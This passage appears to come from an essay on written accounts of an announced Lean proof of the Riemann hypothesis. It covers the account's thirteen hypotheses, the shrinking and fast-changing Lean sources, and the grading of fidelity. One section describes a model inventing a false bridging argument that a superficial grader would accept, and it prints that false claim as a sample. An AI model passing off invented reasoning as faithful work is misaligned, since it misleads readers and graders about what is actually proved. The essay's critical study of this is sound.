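The guide identifies the inputs it takes from the Lean proof and has a section listing what remains to be written. The second version also works through the simplest case of the construction in full and lists the published results the Lean proof uses.

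So the guide proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if the thirteen hypotheses are. The number of hypotheses is a poor measure of how much is missing, because proving one of them can take more work than proving the other twelve together. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas of the code, makes a similar division and locates almost all of the difficulty in a single estimate. Its makers separately checked in Lean that the Riemann hypothesis follows from this estimate.

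Rubinstein reports thorough checks of the Lean code, including an independent kernel's check of the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on. He doesn't report a comparable check of the guide. It probably contains mistakes, given how quickly three models and one mathematician produced it.

### Declared gaps and invented bridges

When a model can't interpret part of a Lean proof, it can either leave a gap and report it, or invent a plausible argument to connect the steps on either side. The invented argument reads better but makes the written proof much less faithful to its source than a reported gap would.

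Lemma 4 of the Erdős account makes a good example. It states that the number of times p divides (m + 1)⋯(m + k) is at most the number of times it divides k!, plus the number of times it divides whichever single factor it divides most. Suppose that a writer can't follow the Lean proof of this. The writer could be open about it:

> We take this bound from the Lean proof and do not prove it here.

Or the writer could make up a reason:

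> This holds because any k consecutive numbers contain at most as many multiples of each power of p as the numbers from 1 to k do.

The made-up reason is false, because two of the numbers 2, 3 and 4 are even but only one of 1, 2 and 3 is. The actual proof allows for one extra multiple of each power, which gives the bound its second term. The bound itself is true. In this example, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is divisible by 2 three times, 3! = 6 is divisible once, and 4, the factor with the most 2s, is divisible twice.

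A grader who checked only whether the text's claims appear in the Lean proof would find the bound there and accept the bridge, so the text would wrongly seem to prove all 14 lemmas. If the text declared the gap instead, it would be correctly counted as proving 13 of the 14 (93%), and everything it said would have a basis in the source.

A declared gap is also easier to check, because it leaves a statement without a proof, which a grader can compare with the corresponding Lean statement by blind back-translation or an equivalence test. Later writers can see where work is needed, which they would probably miss if the text seemed to contain a proof.

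Declaring a gap doesn't guarantee that the Lean proof fills it. If a model states one of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses slightly too strongly, the Lean proof may not establish it. The hypothesis might even be false, in which case the guide's deduction could be valid without establishing its conclusion. Each hypothesis therefore needs its own match in the Lean code. A writer can also overlook a gap and leave it undeclared.

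### A source that changed within a week

For the Riemann hypothesis, it is not even obvious which Lean proof a written account should follow. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same theorems in two editions. The line counts come from Jay's article and from Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*:

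| Version | Date | Lines in total | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | November 20 | 17.5 million | not given |
| Original, trimmed by the Lean community | November 26 | 13.7 million | not given |
| Shorter proof, readable edition | November 25 | 478,000 | about 300,000 |
| Shorter proof, compact edition | November 25 | 113,000 | about 76,000 |

Trimming the original removed only about a fifth of it, so most of the reduction must have come from rewriting. The theorem statements are identical, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition, so either proof is acceptable in Lean. But a text that follows the original proof may not follow the rewritten one, and Rubinstein's guide predates the rewriting. In late November, the newest version listed on his page was still the one from November 22.

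Even the shorter proof kept changing, with Dehaye counting more than 6,000 merged changes in a week and up to 460 an hour at the peak. At that rate, a correspondence table that gives only the names of lemmas can go out of date overnight. The atlas avoids this by linking its 14 components and 107 declarations to a fixed copy of the code. It also marks which parts its makers only read and which they checked one by one. The 107 declarations are a tiny share of the nearly 1.5 million behind the original theorems, though many of the 1.5 million belong to Mathlib or are routine.

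*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original files, links the steps in Alpöge's announcement to places in the code and marks each link as clear, plausible or based on weak evidence. Sothanaphan's table has no such grades, so a reader can't tell an exact match from a loose one. That is a small inconvenience for 14 lemmas, but in a map of a proof this large some links will be guesses, and readers need to know which ones they are.

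The shorter proof should make fidelity easier to check. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the compact edition takes one or two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory. Graders can now inspect the proof states as well as the code on an ordinary computer. Jay also roughly estimates that a written version of the compact edition would take fewer than 1,300 pages, scaling down from the original's 250,000. That assumes the same number of pages per line of code, which is doubtful for code written to be as short as possible.

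The readable edition comes with extensive documentation and guides, which help readers a great deal. But Lean doesn't check this prose, so it adds a lot of text that could be unfaithful to the code, where the original had almost none.

### An account for humans

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a newer account posted on December 2, follows the original Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It offers a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average of a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on).

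The abstract ends by stating that one arithmetic bound is "*not*" derived, although the title suggests a complete proof. The gap is disclosed prominently, but the account is still not a self-contained proof, however short the missing derivation is. Going from thirteen hypotheses to one missing bound may be real progress, or it may mostly reflect a different way of dividing up the same work.

Holtz's account is also harder to grade for fidelity than Sothanaphan's, which had a single Lean file to follow. Two of Holtz's three sources are Lean proofs that may use different arguments, and the third, Rubinstein's guide, is a draft that language models helped to write. A step that matches the guide but neither Lean proof could be a mistake copied from the guide, so a grader would have to check steps against the Lean code before counting them as supported.
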